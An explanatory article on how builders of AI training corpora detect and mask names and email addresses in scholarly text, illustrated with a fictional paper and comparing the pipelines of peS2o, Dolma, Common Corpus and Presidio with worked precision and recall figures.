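# Removing author names and email addresses from AI training text with named-entity recognition

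## Names and contact details in scholarly text, and how software finds them

A language model learns from a training corpus, a very large collection of text that its builders gather from web pages, books, computer code and scientific papers. This text contains many people's names, often with email addresses beside them. Some corpus builders use software to remove or replace the names and addresses before training. The technical term for such details is personally identifiable information, or PII.

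Software finds most names and contact details by two methods. Pattern matching searches for text with a particular form, such as anything shaped like an email address. Named-entity recognition (NER) uses the surrounding words to label stretches of running text as names of people, organisations, places and so on. Deußer, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization*, call NER a cornerstone of the field and say it is often the first pass of a longer pipeline.

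Removing names and contact details from scholarly papers is awkward because authors include them deliberately, so that readers can credit them and write to them. The surnames of dead scientists also appear in the names of tests, units and diseases, where nobody wants them removed.

### Where people appear in a paper

The short paper below is fictional, and so are its people and institutions.

> **Reaction time after night shifts: a Bayesian reanalysis**
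>
> Jane Young¹, Omar Rahimi¹, P. K. Osei²
>
> ¹ Sleep Laboratory, Northmoor University. ² Harrow Bay Hospital.
>
> {jane, omar}@uni.edu. Correspondence: p.osei@harrowbay.example. ORCID: 0000-0000-0000-0001.
>
> We reanalyse the reaction times from Brown and Petrova (2019), report a Bayes factor and compare the groups with Student's t. Young nurses recovered faster than older ones. One participant, Ada Flynn, kept a diary. Another, the only midwife on the island, withdrew in May.
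>
> Code: github.com/omar-rahimi/night-shift
>
> Author contributions: J.Y. designed the study, O.R. wrote the code and P.K.O. recruited the nurses.
>
> Acknowledgements: We thank May Torres for proofreading. Grant NB-2207 paid for the work.
>
> Reference: Brown, S., and Petrova, I. (2019). Night work and attention. *Journal of Shift Studies*.

| Place in the paper | Example | Does it point to one person by itself? | Does it have a fixed form? |
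|---|---|---|---|
| Byline | Jane Young | Yes | No |
| Affiliation | Sleep Laboratory, Northmoor University | No | No |
| Contact line | p.osei@harrowbay.example | Yes | Yes, with variants |
| ORCID, a registry number for one researcher | 0000-0000-0000-0001 | Yes | Yes |
| In-text citation | Brown and Petrova (2019) | Yes, through the reference list | Partly |
| Named participant | Ada Flynn | Yes | No |
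| Described participant | the only midwife on the island | With local knowledge | No |
| Code link | github.com/omar-rahimi | Yes | Yes |
| Author contributions | J.Y. | Only beside the byline | Partly |
| Acknowledgements | May Torres; grant NB-2207 | The name does, the grant number does not | No |
| Reference list | Brown, S. | Yes, with the title | Partly |

Real first pages look much the same. Deußer and colleagues' survey opens with six names, superscript numbers that tie each name to one or both of two German institutions, and a footnote with one author's email address and ORCID. Text extracted from a PDF is rarely this neat. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) describes how extraction can put line breaks inside a name, leave parts of a paper's header slightly out of order, and separate accents from their letters. For example, "Omar Rahimi¹" may become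 "Omar" at the end of one line and "Rahimi1" at the start of the next.

Names also appear outside the header, in citations. *OCR++* (Singh, Barua and colleagues, 2016) presents software that extracts the parts of a paper for digital libraries, and it collects sixteen styles of in-text citation. Fifteen of them include an author's surname, and the other is a list of numbers in brackets. A paper that cites by author and year repeats other people's surnames throughout its text.

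### Direct and indirect identifiers

A direct identifier, such as a full name, an email address or an ORCID, is enough by itself to name or reach one person. An indirect identifier points to a person only in combination with other details. *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (Pilán, Lison and colleagues, 2022) presents 1,268 court cases from the European Court of Human Rights with every personal detail marked by hand. Its open-ended list of indirect identifiers includes gender, nationality, employer, city of residence and acquaintances. The paper cites an estimate that gender, birth date and postal code together single out between 63% and 87% of the population of the United States.

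The fictional paper doesn't name the midwife, but anybody from the island knows who she is. Medlock gives a similar case in *An Introduction to NLP-based Textual Anonymisation*, where a sentence describes John Brown as "the long jump record holder" and he can still be identified after his name is deleted. Software that looks for names would miss such a phrase. Somebody who knows that the fictional paper is about night shifts and came out of Northmoor's Sleep Laboratory on grant NB-2207 needs little more to identify its authors.

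The distinction between direct and indirect identifiers is not entirely sharp. Many people are called Jane Young, so the name identifies one of them only alongside other details, such as a laboratory or a topic. The initials "J.Y." identify nobody without the byline. Pilán and colleagues use "de-identification" to mean removing only direct identifiers. In their usage and in European data-protection law, anonymisation also requires masking indirect identifiers. Almost everything that corpus builders do to names is therefore de-identification.

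### Pattern matching

A pattern, or regular expression, is a formula for strings of characters. A common one for email addresses is

`[A-Za-z0-9._%+-]+@[A-Za-z0-9.-]+\.[A-Za-z]{2,}`

A regular expression for email addresses can match one or more letters, digits or listed symbols, then an @, then more letters, digits, dots or hyphens, then a dot and at least two letters. A program scans the text and marks every string that fits this pattern, such as `p.osei@harrowbay.example`.

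An email pattern that does not permit a closing brace before the @ finds no match in `{jane, omar}@uni.edu`, so both addresses stay in the text. *Detecting Personal Information in Training Corpora* (Subramani, Luccioni and colleagues, 2023) gives a pattern that allows braces, because the standard for email addresses allows them. On this line it matches `omar}@uni.edu` but stops at the space, leaving `{jane,` in the text.

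Shared addresses like this are common enough in papers that Singh and colleagues wrote rules for them. They found four ways of giving an email address: the plain form, a list of users in curly brackets, a list in square brackets, and a form with the user and department inside the brackets and the rest of the domain outside. On test articles from a hand-labelled set of 138 papers, their rules retrieved 93% of the email text. GROBID, the best of seven extractors in an earlier comparison, retrieved 20%. The rules were written to collect addresses, but they could also be used to delete them.

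Patterns also work for other text with a fixed form. *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) includes a pattern for LinkedIn and GitHub profile links, which would catch the code link above. A filter that covers only email addresses would leave that link in place, and the link contains Omar Rahimi's name.

Names have little fixed form for a pattern to match. A pattern for two capitalised words in a row catches Jane Young, but it also catches Harrow Bay and Sleep Laboratory, and it misses P. K. Osei. Subramani and colleagues searched two web-scale corpora for personal information and gave up on a pattern for names because every candidate returned too many false hits. Yashwant and colleagues generated 100 synthetic résumés containing 900 personal details and gave the software each résumé owner's name in advance. Patterns plus that known name caught 800 of the details.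 The 100 they missed were the referees' names, one on each résumé.

### Named-entity recognition

NER has to find where a name starts, where it ends and what sort of thing it names. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Sequence Labeling for Parts of Speech and Named Entities*, explain the usual trick for turning this into a simple task: give every token, meaning every word or punctuation mark, one label. B marks the first token of a name, I a later token inside it, and O anything outside. Each type of entity has its own B and I, so a tagger with four types chooses among nine labels. "Jane Young thanked Ada" comes out as

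`Jane/B-PER Young/I-PER thanked/O Ada/B-PER`

The separate B tag is useful in bylines because text extraction can lose the comma between names. In "Jane Young Omar Rahimi", the B on "Omar" shows that a second person's name starts there.

A tagger learns to do this from text that people have labelled by hand. For each token it works out which label is likeliest, given the token and its neighbours. How much rides on the neighbours is easy to see in one sentence with its correct labels:

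`Young/B-PER checked/O the/O Bayes/O factor/O against/O Student/O 's/O t/O in/O May/O`

"Young" can be an adjective or a surname, and at the start of a sentence the capital letter doesn't help to tell them apart, but the next word does. In "Young checked", the verb needs a person as its subject, so "Young" is a surname. In "Young nurses recovered faster", a noun follows, so "Young" should be labeled O, meaning it is not part of a named entity. "Bayes" is a surname, and only the word "factor" shows that "Bayes factor" is a statistical quantity. "Student" is harder, because William Gosset published his test under that pen name in 1908 and "Student's t" has the same grammar as a phrase like "Rahimi's code". "May" can be a month in one part of a paper and a proofreader's name in the acknowledgements.

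The right label can also be disputed. An annotator labeling text for general purposes might reasonably mark "Bayes" as a person. A tagger trained on those labels would then be correct by the annotator's standard but not by the corpus builder's. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate ambiguity of entity type with "Washington", which can refer to a person, a sports team, a city or a government.

Scientific vocabulary makes names even harder to detect, because many minerals, bacteria and syndromes have names that look like surnames. In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organisation, syndrome, mineral or bacterium, and put them in two-sentence snippets where they could refer to either a person or a thing. For example, the surname Adomite resembles the mineral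 adamite, and several language models took "traces of Adomite" for a substance. Phrases like "traces of" are common in geology papers. Flair, a conventional NER tagger, found 96.5% of popular American first names in these snippets, 83% of the ambiguous names and 41% of the mineral-like ones. These rates don't apply to ordinary prose, because the snippets were designed to mislead, and untrained human readers recognised only about two thirds of a sample of the harder names.

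The byline poses the opposite problem because it contains no sentence. Singh and colleagues' extractor uses layout instead. It looks for bold type, font size and position, and accepts author names only in the first section or within 120 tokens of the title. It still retrieved just 65% of authors' first and last names, at 91% precision, and irregular spacing between the parts of a name caused much of the loss. A plain-text corpus also lacks font sizes.

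### Masking and surrogates

After the software has marked a span, the exact stretch of characters it takes for an identifier, something has to happen to it. Medlock distinguishes a blank, a label for the category, and an invented value of the same type. Later tools add numbers to the labels. On one sentence the results look like this:

- Original: Ada Flynn kept a diary at Harrow Bay Hospital.
- Blank: [REDACTED] kept a diary at [REDACTED].
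- Category: [NAME] kept a diary at [ORGANISATION].
- Numbered: PERSON1 kept a diary at ORGANISATION1.
- Surrogate: Ruth Calder kept a diary at Stonefield Hospital.

The middle three are forms of masking, and each uses a placeholder. If the placeholders are numbered, a reader can see when the same person is mentioned again, but only if the software gives both mentions the same number. Yashwant and colleagues give each distinct string its own number, ignoring capitals, so "Jane Young" and "JANE YOUNG" would get the same number, but "Young" alone would get a different one.

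Replacing names with surrogates keeps the text natural but takes more care. When Medlock prepared a corpus of about 2,500 personal emails for release, he made sure that a given name always received the same substitute. He could pick first names, surnames and some places at random from lists, but he spent days replacing organisations by hand, because a replacement for *The Financial Times* has to sound like a financial newspaper. In scientific papers, unlike in emails, surrogates also corrupt citations. Changing "Brown and Petrova (2019)" to "Hill and Moss (2019)" makes the text cite a paper that does not exist. Surrogates also make the software's mistakes harder to spot, because a real name it has missed looks like another surrogate.

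### Precision, recall and F1

A detector can go wrong in two ways. A false negative is an identifier that it misses and that stays in the text. A false positive is a harmless word that it marks. With TP for the identifiers correctly marked, FN for false negatives and FP for false positives:

- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of the identifiers present that the detector finds;
- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of its marks that really are identifiers;
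- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), their harmonic mean, which sits closer to the lower of the two.

Suppose a builder wants to remove personal names and email addresses from the fictional paper, which contains twelve names and three addresses. The names are three in the byline, two in the citation, Ada Flynn, three sets of initials, May Torres and two in the reference list. The simple email pattern finds Osei's address and misses the two in braces. Suppose the NER tagger finds every name except the initials. This is a plausible failure, since OpenAI (2026) lists initials among the things that its own detector, Privacy Filter, may miss. Suppose the tagger also marks "Bayes", "Student" and the "Young" of "Young nurses".

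That makes TP = 10, FN = 5 and FP = 3.

- Recall = 10 / 15 = 0.67
- Precision = 10 / 13 = 0.77
- F1 = 2 × 0.77 × 0.67 / (0.77 + 0.67) = 0.71

F1 does not show whether errors are misses or false alarms. A detector with three misses and seven false alarms on the same paper would also score 0.71 (24/34), but it would leave two fewer identifiers in the text.

Scores also depend on what counts as one item. If the tagger marks only "Osei" in "P. K. Osei", the strictest common rule gives no credit for part of a name and counts both a miss and a false alarm. Recall drops to 9/15, or 0.60, precision to 9/13, or 0.69, and F1 to 0.64. Medlock scored one tagger's output on his emails in several ways and got an F1 of 73.9% counting word by word and 65.8% under the strict rule. Two published scores are hard to compare unless they were counted the same way.

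Pilán and colleagues argue for counting people instead of mentions, since one surviving mention is enough to give a person away. They treat an identifier as protected only if the software masks every occurrence of it. The fictional paper has seven people in it apart from the midwife. Brown, Petrova, Flynn and Torres are fully masked. Young, Rahimi and Osei each have at least their initials left, and two of them an email address as well. So the detector that found two thirds of the identifiers has protected four people out of seven, and the three it failed are the authors. (For Osei the rule is arguably too harsh, as "P.K.O." says little once the byline has gone.)

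Recall is harder to measure than precision. A reviewer can estimate precision by checking a sample of the detector's marks, but estimating recall means reading unmarked text to find what the detector missed. Subramani and colleagues ran Presidio, Microsoft's open-source PII toolkit, over C4, a filtered web crawl of 365 million documents. In samples of 200 marks of each type, 99% of the email marks and 52% of the name marks were correct. The researchers could not report recall because they had no text with every identifier already labelled.

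### What each kind of error costs

For privacy, missing a name is worse than removing an ordinary word by mistake, because the name stays in every copy of the corpus and reaches every model trained on it. Even a low miss rate leaves many names in a large corpus. Presidio marked 1.44 billion names in C4, and if 52% of those were real, that is about 750 million. With 99% recall, 7.5 million of those 750 million names would remain in the text.

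Developers can increase a detector's recall by penalizing missed tokens more heavily during training, but this lowers its precision. Pilán and colleagues trained a model on their court cases three times, with the penalty for a missed token set at one, five and ten times the penalty for a false alarm. Recall rose from 0.85 to 0.91 to 0.94, while precision fell from 0.93 to 0.86 to 0.77.

A high recall score can be misleading because recall counts all identifiers equally. *Neural Text Sanitization with Privacy Risk Indicators* (2023) points out that missing a full name is more serious than missing a vague detail. In tests by Pilán and colleagues, Presidio's default settings gave a recall of 0.71 over all identifiers but only 0.46 on direct identifiers, largely because it had no category for court case numbers, which directly identify the applicant. A detector with no category for ORCIDs could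 miss them in the same way.

*RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests anonymisation tools by whether somebody can still work out who the person is, rather than by recall. The researchers generated English texts around 100 profiles drawn from US census data and ran the tools over them. A language model then tried to recover the person's details from what was left. An attack succeeded if it recovered a direct identifier, or enough indirect ones to give at least roughly a one-in-five chance of picking the right person. Averaged over the tools, it succeeded for 44% of texts with identifiers in standard forms and 69% of texts with identifiers in odd forms. In the texts with standard forms, the tools had usually caught the direct identifiers, and the indirect ones made people identifiable. The texts were medical, chatbot and meeting conversations, not papers, though papers also contain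 odd forms such as `{jane, omar}@uni.edu`.

A single false alarm does little harm, but there can be many. On the court cases, a general NER model that masked nearly every type of entity it could label reached a recall of 0.91 with a precision of 0.44. Technical text with many numbers also produces many false alarms. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) examined 4,648 tutoring messages that a data provider's system had redacted, and found that 65% of them contained redactions of things that were not PII and that 93% of the supposed phone numbers were something else. On primary-care notes, *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (2026) reports that a general detector from OpenAI masked 11.5% of the characters that were not PII, compared with 0.3% for one of the MedDeID models.

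In the fictional paper, the three false alarms leave a "[NAME] factor", a comparison "with [NAME]'s t" and the finding that "[NAME] nurses recovered faster than older ones". The first two remove the names of methods, and the third leaves a main result that no longer makes sense. A model trained on many papers processed this way gets placeholders where the terms should be. Correct detections also remove some useful information. For example, "[NAME] and [NAME] (2019)" counts as two hits but no longer identifies the study the data came from.

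The obvious fix for words wrongly marked as names is a stop-list of words that the software must leave alone. Yashwant and colleagues needed one for their résumés because their tagger took the "jack" in "pallet jack" for a person, and they expect every project to need its own list. Their software unmarks any name that contains a listed word, so adding "Young" to protect a phrase like "Young nurses" would also leave the author Jane Young in the byline.

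## The peS2o and Dolma corpora, cleaned without name recognition

A corpus builder who skips name recognition avoids mistaking "Bayes" for a person. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, ran no name tagger on peS2o or Dolma, two public corpora that other builders have since reused. peS2o holds about 39 million scientific papers and abstracts. Dolma includes peS2o and has three trillion tokens of web pages, code, Reddit posts, books and encyclopedia articles. peS2o still lacks most bylines because the software that converted PDFs to text stored the authors' names separately, and nobody copied them back.

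### From PDF to plain text

peS2o starts from S2ORC, a corpus of papers from Semantic Scholar, the institute's search engine for research. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's in My Big Data?*, describe S2ORC as English papers with their abstracts, full text, figures, tables and references. In January 2023 it held 11.3 million papers. Soldaini and Lo (2023), in *peS2o (Pretraining Efficiently on S2ORC)*, explain how they turned these into training text:

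1. GROBID, extraction software for scientific papers, reads each PDF and gives every stretch of text a role, such as author, affiliation, section header, paragraph or reference.
2. The builders keep the section headers and paragraphs. They discard figures, tables, references and other material that is not running text.
3. They take the title and abstract from Semantic Scholar's database instead of the PDF.
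4. They drop papers that are not in English, that have fewer than 500 words or five paragraphs, or that appeared before 1970, since scanning has often ruined the text of older papers.
5. They delete any section whose words are, on average, extremely rare on the web, which usually means that the text is garbled.

The threshold in step 5 is an average log probability of −20. With natural logarithms, that is about two occurrences per billion words. Most surnames are much more common than that, so the rule would not usually delete a list of people.

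GROBID works much like a name tagger, but its labels mark the parts of a paper. Foppiano, Takeshita and colleagues (2025), in *SciLaD*, put its speed at about 120 pages a second on one ordinary server, roughly 400 times the speed of Nougat, a neural network that reads images of pages. That speed makes it practical for tens of millions of papers.

Version 2 of peS2o, the one in Dolma, has about 8.2 million full papers in its training split and 30.6 million records with only a title and an abstract. Version 1 had the same number of full papers but nearly twice as many abstracts. For version 2, the builders removed abstracts with scanning errors such as "A b stra ct".

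### Which names go and which stay

The fictional paper about night shifts is too short for peS2o. If Jane Young and her colleagues had written 5,000 words, the cleaning would remove the byline with their names, along with their affiliations, email addresses and ORCID, because none of these is a paragraph or a section header. It would also remove the reference list, which mentions Brown and Petrova once each. Soldaini and Lo do not give privacy as a reason for these removals, and their process has no step for finding personal details.

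In-text citations stay. Elazar and colleagues found runs of bracketed numbers, which are numbered citations, among the most common ten-token strings in S2ORC and peS2o. Citations by author and year also sit inside paragraphs, so "Brown and Petrova (2019)" should stay too. The name of the midwife, Ada Flynn, and the code link containing Omar Rahimi's name also stay. Acknowledgements and author contributions are paragraphs under headings, and no step removes them, so May Torres's name, the grant number and the authors' initials probably stay too.

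In total, peS2o's steps remove eight of the fifteen names and addresses, a recall of 0.53, compared with 0.67 for the imaginary tagger combined with a simple email pattern. But they leave "Bayes factor", "Student's t" and "Young nurses" alone, so the main result still makes sense.

The two methods also hide different people. The tagger leaves traces of only the three authors. peS2o's steps hide two of those authors, Young and Osei, whose initials mean little without a byline, but leave the other five people in the text. This protects the wrong people, since the authors wanted to be found and the people left in the text include Ada Flynn, who only kept a diary.

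All of this assumes that GROBID assigns the right roles. If it takes a contact line for a paragraph, the addresses stay in the text. It may do so fairly often with unusual layouts, since an older version missed most of the email text in the comparison that Singh and colleagues reported. (An address that GROBID fails to recognise may still end up outside the paragraphs.)

Anyone who has the corpus can recover the authors' names. Each peS2o document carries its Semantic Scholar ID, and Soldaini and Lo point out that a query with this ID returns the paper's details, including its authors. The ID is stored in a separate field from the text, so a model trained on the text alone never sees it. Deleting the ID would do little to hide the names, because the title would remain and a web search for it leads to the same names. Authors can also use the ID to check whether one of their papers is in the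 corpus.

### Dolma's patterns for web pages

In *Dolma*, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) searched only the web pages, Reddit posts and code for personal details. They looked for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (numbers that identify computers on a network) because Subramani and colleagues had shown that patterns could find these three types with high precision.

Dolma's builders ruled out detectors that use a trained model, such as Presidio, because the corpus was too big. Their own processing software needed 122 processor-hours per terabyte for a standard set of web filters, and at that rate the 200 terabytes of raw text take about five days on a machine with 192 virtual processors. A neural tagger needs far more computation than pattern matching because it has to run a network over every sentence. The builders accepted that patterns would be less accurate.

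What happens to a web page depends on the number of matches:

- With five or fewer, the software replaces each match with a marker that gives its type, such as email address.
- With six or more, it deletes the whole page. The builders reasoned that a page full of phone numbers and addresses probably exposes other personal details too.

Reddit posts are short, so the builders deleted any post with a match. For code, they added a separate tool that finds passwords and keys, and removed every file it flagged.

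The phone pattern matches ten digits in groups of three, three and four, as in North America, so it misses many numbers from elsewhere. (The corpus's datasheet swaps the headings for the phone and IP address patterns, evidently by mistake.) The email pattern allows at most one punctuation mark between the address and the next space, so it matches `p.osei@harrowbay.example.` at the end of a sentence but not `(p.osei@harrowbay.example).`, where a bracket and a full stop follow the address. Papers often print addresses in brackets like this, for instance in offers to share data on request.

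It is unclear how much text the rule affected. In their main text, Soldaini and colleagues report that it masked matches in 0.02% of web documents and deleted 0.001%. Their datasheet gives 0.05% for masking and 0.11% for deletion, without explaining the difference. The main text's figures are hard to believe. Elazar and colleagues used the same email pattern on C4, the filtered web crawl that Subramani and colleagues also searched, and estimated 7.6 million addresses in 365 million pages, or about 210 per 10,000 pages. If Dolma's web pages were similar and the rule affected only 2.1 in every 10,000, the affected pages would have to contain about a hundred addresses each on average. The datasheet's figures imply about thirteen. Dolma's crawl is newer than C4, and its percentages may include pages that other filters later discarded, but these differences would have to be very large to explain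 the gap.

The builders also trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on up to 150 billion tokens each to test whether masking these details instead of removing them changed performance. They found no difference, which they had expected because the rule affected so little text. The experiment measured benchmark scores, so it does not show whether masking keeps a model from repeating somebody's address.

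### The papers that the patterns skipped

peS2o went into Dolma "as-is", in the builders' words. Their reason was that its makers had already prepared it for training language models. They did remove papers in which a token or sequence repeats more than 100 times, but they did not run the three patterns. Since Soldaini and Lo had not searched for email addresses either, the addresses that GROBID left in the paragraphs went through both pipelines untouched.

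Running all three patterns on the papers would also have flagged many strings that were not personal information. In peS2o, Elazar and colleagues got 431,069 matches for email addresses, 736,810 for phone numbers and 239,912 for IP addresses. After checking samples, they estimated that 97% of the email matches were real, but only 31% of the phone matches and none of the IP matches. By those estimates, about 46% of the 1.4 million matches were real. One of the false phone numbers was part of the approval number from a university's ethics board. Dolma's rule would have masked many such numbers and deleted papers that contained six or more of them.

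Using the email pattern alone would have been a much better tradeoff, masking about 418,000 real addresses with about 13,000 false positives in a corpus of 44 billion tokens.

### Counting the addresses in peS2o and S2ORC

The figure of 418,000 comes from an audit of ten corpora, in which Elazar and colleagues counted the matches for each pattern and multiplied the count by the pattern's precision. To estimate precision, they drew 100,000 documents from each corpus and checked up to 100 matches of each type by hand. The results for the two corpora of papers were:

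| Corpus and type | Matches | Checked by hand | Real | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| peS2o, email | 431,069 | 100 | 97 | 418,000 |
| S2ORC, email | 630,130 | 10 | 10 | 630,000 |
| peS2o, phone | 736,810 | 13 | 4 | 227,000 |
| S2ORC, phone | 1,465,947 | 1 | 1 | 1,466,000 |

The estimate of the number of email addresses in peS2o is fairly reliable. Of 100 matches checked, 97 were real addresses, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the precision of about 91% to 99% and a total of roughly 394,000 to 428,000 addresses.

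The figure of 630,000 for S2ORC is much less reliable. All ten matches the auditors checked were real, but that would still happen about one time in twenty if only 74% of matches were real (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05), and the total would then be about 466,000. The auditors also found only ten matches in 100,000 papers, whereas a random sample of that size should contain about 5,600 if there are 630,000 matches in all 11.2 million papers. Either a small number of papers contain most of the addresses, or the sample was not random, or one of the published figures is wrong. The same doubt applies to the phone numbers in both corpora, and one checked match is too few to support an estimate of 1.5 million.

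To turn the total for peS2o into a rate per paper, one has to know which documents the auditors counted. They used version 2, which has 39 million documents, and dividing by that number gives about one address per 100 documents. But their own count for peS2o is 8,242,162 documents, exactly the number of full papers in the training split. The median length in their data, 4,582 tokens, also fits full papers and not abstracts. The right sum is therefore

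418,137 / 8,242,162 = 0.051,

or about five addresses for every 100 papers. The same sum for S2ORC gives 5.6. The filters that turned S2ORC into peS2o thus barely changed the rate, and peS2o has fewer addresses mainly because it has fewer papers.

Five in 100 is low for papers, which usually have an address on the first page. If every PDF had exactly one, dropping the header would have removed 95% of the addresses without anyone searching for them. peS2o has between nine and ten addresses per million tokens, compared with 47 in OpenWebText, a corpus of web pages that people had linked to on Reddit.

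The true number of addresses in peS2o is probably higher than 418,000. The auditors did not estimate recall, and their pattern has the same problems with brackets and full stops as Dolma's. It also counts `{jane, omar}@uni.edu` as one address. But Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that some matches belong to offices, not people. They did not count personal names, which must be far more numerous in peS2o than email addresses, judging by the citations alone.

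### What newer corpora do

These leftovers have already gone into several models. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists peS2o among the sources for OLMo 2, the institute's second family of open models. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, was trained on one and a half passes through its data mixture, so the same address may have appeared more than once. Training on an address does not necessarily mean that a model memorises it and can repeat it.

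Other dataset builders have extended peS2o or copied its method. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a collection of openly licensed text, takes papers from version 3 of peS2o, which runs to October 2024, and keeps only those with a suitable licence. It also includes arXiv papers converted from LaTeX files through a web-page format. These papers don't pass through GROBID, so what happens to their bylines depends on the conversion software.

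Foppiano and colleagues built SciLaD, a corpus of 11 million English papers in plain text. GROBID again does most of the parsing, and the text consists of paragraphs and captions, with in-text citations in their original form. The remaining steps filter by language and quality and remove duplicates, but none detects personal details. The team also offers the parsed files for 35 million papers. These keep the structure and bibliographic data, so readers can look up the missing names there.

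The Allen Institute for AI has replaced peS2o with a new set of scientific PDFs, described in *Olmo 3* (2025). A different program, olmOCR, converts the pages to text, and a model then decides whether to drop each document as a whole. The filter is meant to remove documents that contain government ID numbers or login details, or that link medical, employment or similar information to a particular person. Applied literally, the second criterion would remove almost every paper, because a byline links a name to an employer. The filter therefore also considers the type of document, removing a bank statement that gives someone's name and employer but keeping a research article with the same information.

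This deals with a risk that peS2o's steps don't address, such as a scanned medical form among the PDFs. It also puts authors' names back in the training text, and in a larger corpus. The papers went into the Allen Institute for AI's *Dolma 3 Pool*, which has over nine trillion tokens. Placeholder Labs, a little-known publisher of training data, took 35 million documents from that pool for its own collection and combined them with peS2o papers from the Common Pile. The collection keeps citations and bibliographies, and so the names of everybody the papers cite.

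Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed names from papers more thoroughly than anyone else in this group, though not for privacy. In *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training*, they prepared 1.8 million arXiv papers to teach models to write. They kept the body of each paper and deleted the references, acknowledgements, appendices, funding statements and citation markers, because these refer to things the model would not see in training.

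| Part of the paper | peS2o | SciLaD, plain text | Olmo 3 science PDFs | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byline | Dropped | Dropped | Kept | Dropped |
| In-text citations | Kept | Kept | Kept | Dropped |
| Acknowledgements | Probably kept | Probably kept | Probably kept | Dropped |
| Named participants | Kept | Kept | Kept, unless the filter drops the paper | Kept |
| Reference list | Dropped | Dropped | Kept | Dropped |

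Applied to the fictional paper, the deletions by Xu and colleagues would remove eleven of the fifteen names and addresses, one more than the imaginary tagger and email pattern found. Ada Flynn and the three sets of initials would stay. The deletions would also leave "Bayes" and "Student" in the text.

This cleaning damages citations. In a LaTeX file, an author usually cites a paper with a command, and the names appear only in the PDF. If a dataset builder deletes the command, the fictional paper reads "We reanalyse the reaction times from, report a Bayes factor", and the model cannot learn whose data it was. If the authors typed "Brown and Petrova" by hand, the names stay.

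Removing names by section also works only for documents that put them in predictable places. Web pages, letters and court judgments have no standard section for names, so a corpus builder who wants to remove them has to find them one by one.

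## The Common Corpus pipeline and the Presidio toolkit

Dataset builders who have to find personal details one by one often start with Microsoft's Presidio, which combines pattern matching with NER. Thoughtworks (2026), a software consultancy, put Presidio in the "Trial" category of its November technology review and warned that it isn't foolproof. The pipeline for Common Corpus, a collection of about two trillion tokens, ran Presidio over the text, including scientific papers, but did not use it to look for names.

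### How Presidio works

Presidio has an analyser, which marks spans, and an anonymiser, which rewrites them. Suppose a paper contains the sentence "For the diaries, write to Jane Young at jane@uni.edu." Going by Microsoft's *Presidio Analyzer* and the pages that accompany it in the documentation, the steps are:

1. A language model, by default one from the open-source library spaCy, splits the sentence into tokens, finds the dictionary form of each word and labels the names. It should label "Jane Young" as a person.
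2. A set of recognisers searches for particular types of detail. The email recogniser matches a pattern and then checks that the match is a valid address. The recogniser for IBANs, which are international bank account numbers, also computes a checksum, an arithmetic test that most random strings of digits fail.
3. Each mark gets a type, a start, an end and a confidence score. If a telling word such as "phone" stands nearby, Presidio raises the score.
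4. Presidio drops every mark whose score is below a threshold that the builder sets.
5. The anonymiser rewrites the remaining spans. By default it puts the type in angle brackets, which gives "For the diaries, write to `<PERSON>` at `<EMAIL_ADDRESS>`."

Microsoft's *PII entities supported by Presidio* lists several dozen entity types, many of them national ID numbers. It has no entry for ORCIDs, so anyone who wants to remove them from papers has to add a pattern for them.

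Microsoft's *Example 6*, which looks for American zip codes, shows how context words affect Presidio's scores. Any five digits fit the pattern, so a match starts with a score of only 0.01. If the word "zip" is nearby, Presidio adds 0.35, then raises the total to 0.4, the minimum for matches with context. With a threshold of 0.3, Presidio would remove the number from "My zip code is 90210" but not from "90210 cells". The developer has to set the threshold, because the default of 0 lets every match through.

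Thresholds are much less useful for names. Microsoft notes that spaCy models generally give no confidence for individual predictions, so Presidio assigns each one a default score. If spaCy mistakes the "Young" in "Young nurses" for a person, it gets the same score as the author Jane Young. Unless context words change some of the scores, a threshold keeps either all of spaCy's name detections or none. A builder who wants to balance missed names against false alarms needs a different NER model, and Presidio accepts others.

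The anonymiser changes only the spans that the analyser marks. In an example from Microsoft's *Presidio Anonymizer*, the analyser marks "Inigo" but not the surname, and the output is "My name is `<NAME>` Montoya." When one span lies inside another, the anonymiser uses the longer one. When two spans partly overlap, it applies both, so "I'm George Washington Square Park" can become "I'm `<PERSON>``<LOCATION>`." Instead of inserting a label, it can delete the span, replace some of its characters with asterisks, encrypt it, or pass it to a custom function, such as one that invents a new name.

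### What Common Corpus removed

Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) built Common Corpus at PleIAs, a company in Paris, using only text in the public domain or under open licences. The scientific part holds papers, theses, book reviews and clinical trials, about 85% of them in English. The team found most of these through OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, and kept the ones whose licence permits reuse.

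Langlais and colleagues used Presidio to find phone numbers, email addresses, IBANs, IP addresses and URLs in Common Corpus. They did not include personal names, although they define PII as any information that can distinguish or trace a person, which covers a full name. Removing names from the whole corpus would have ruined some of it, such as the part that turns the Wikidata database into sentences like "Franz Liszt country of citizenship Kingdom of Hungary", which are useless without the name. Names could still be removed from only the papers in the corpus.

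In the fictional paper about night shifts, the list covers the three email addresses and the code link. All twelve names stay, unless the conversion from PDF loses some. Even if Presidio caught every address, it would find only 3 of the 15 names and addresses, a recall of 0.20, compared with 0.53 for peS2o's steps, which don't search for people's names. The first page of the *Common Corpus* paper has ten authors' names and one email address, which contains the first author's given name. The rule would replace the address but leave all ten names, including his full name a few lines above it.

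Filtering URLs hides Omar Rahimi's name in the code link, which an email filter would miss. But papers also contain many DOI links to the publications they cite. If Presidio's URL recogniser catches those too, the reference list keeps the cited authors' names but loses the links to their work, which is nearly the opposite of what a privacy filter should do.

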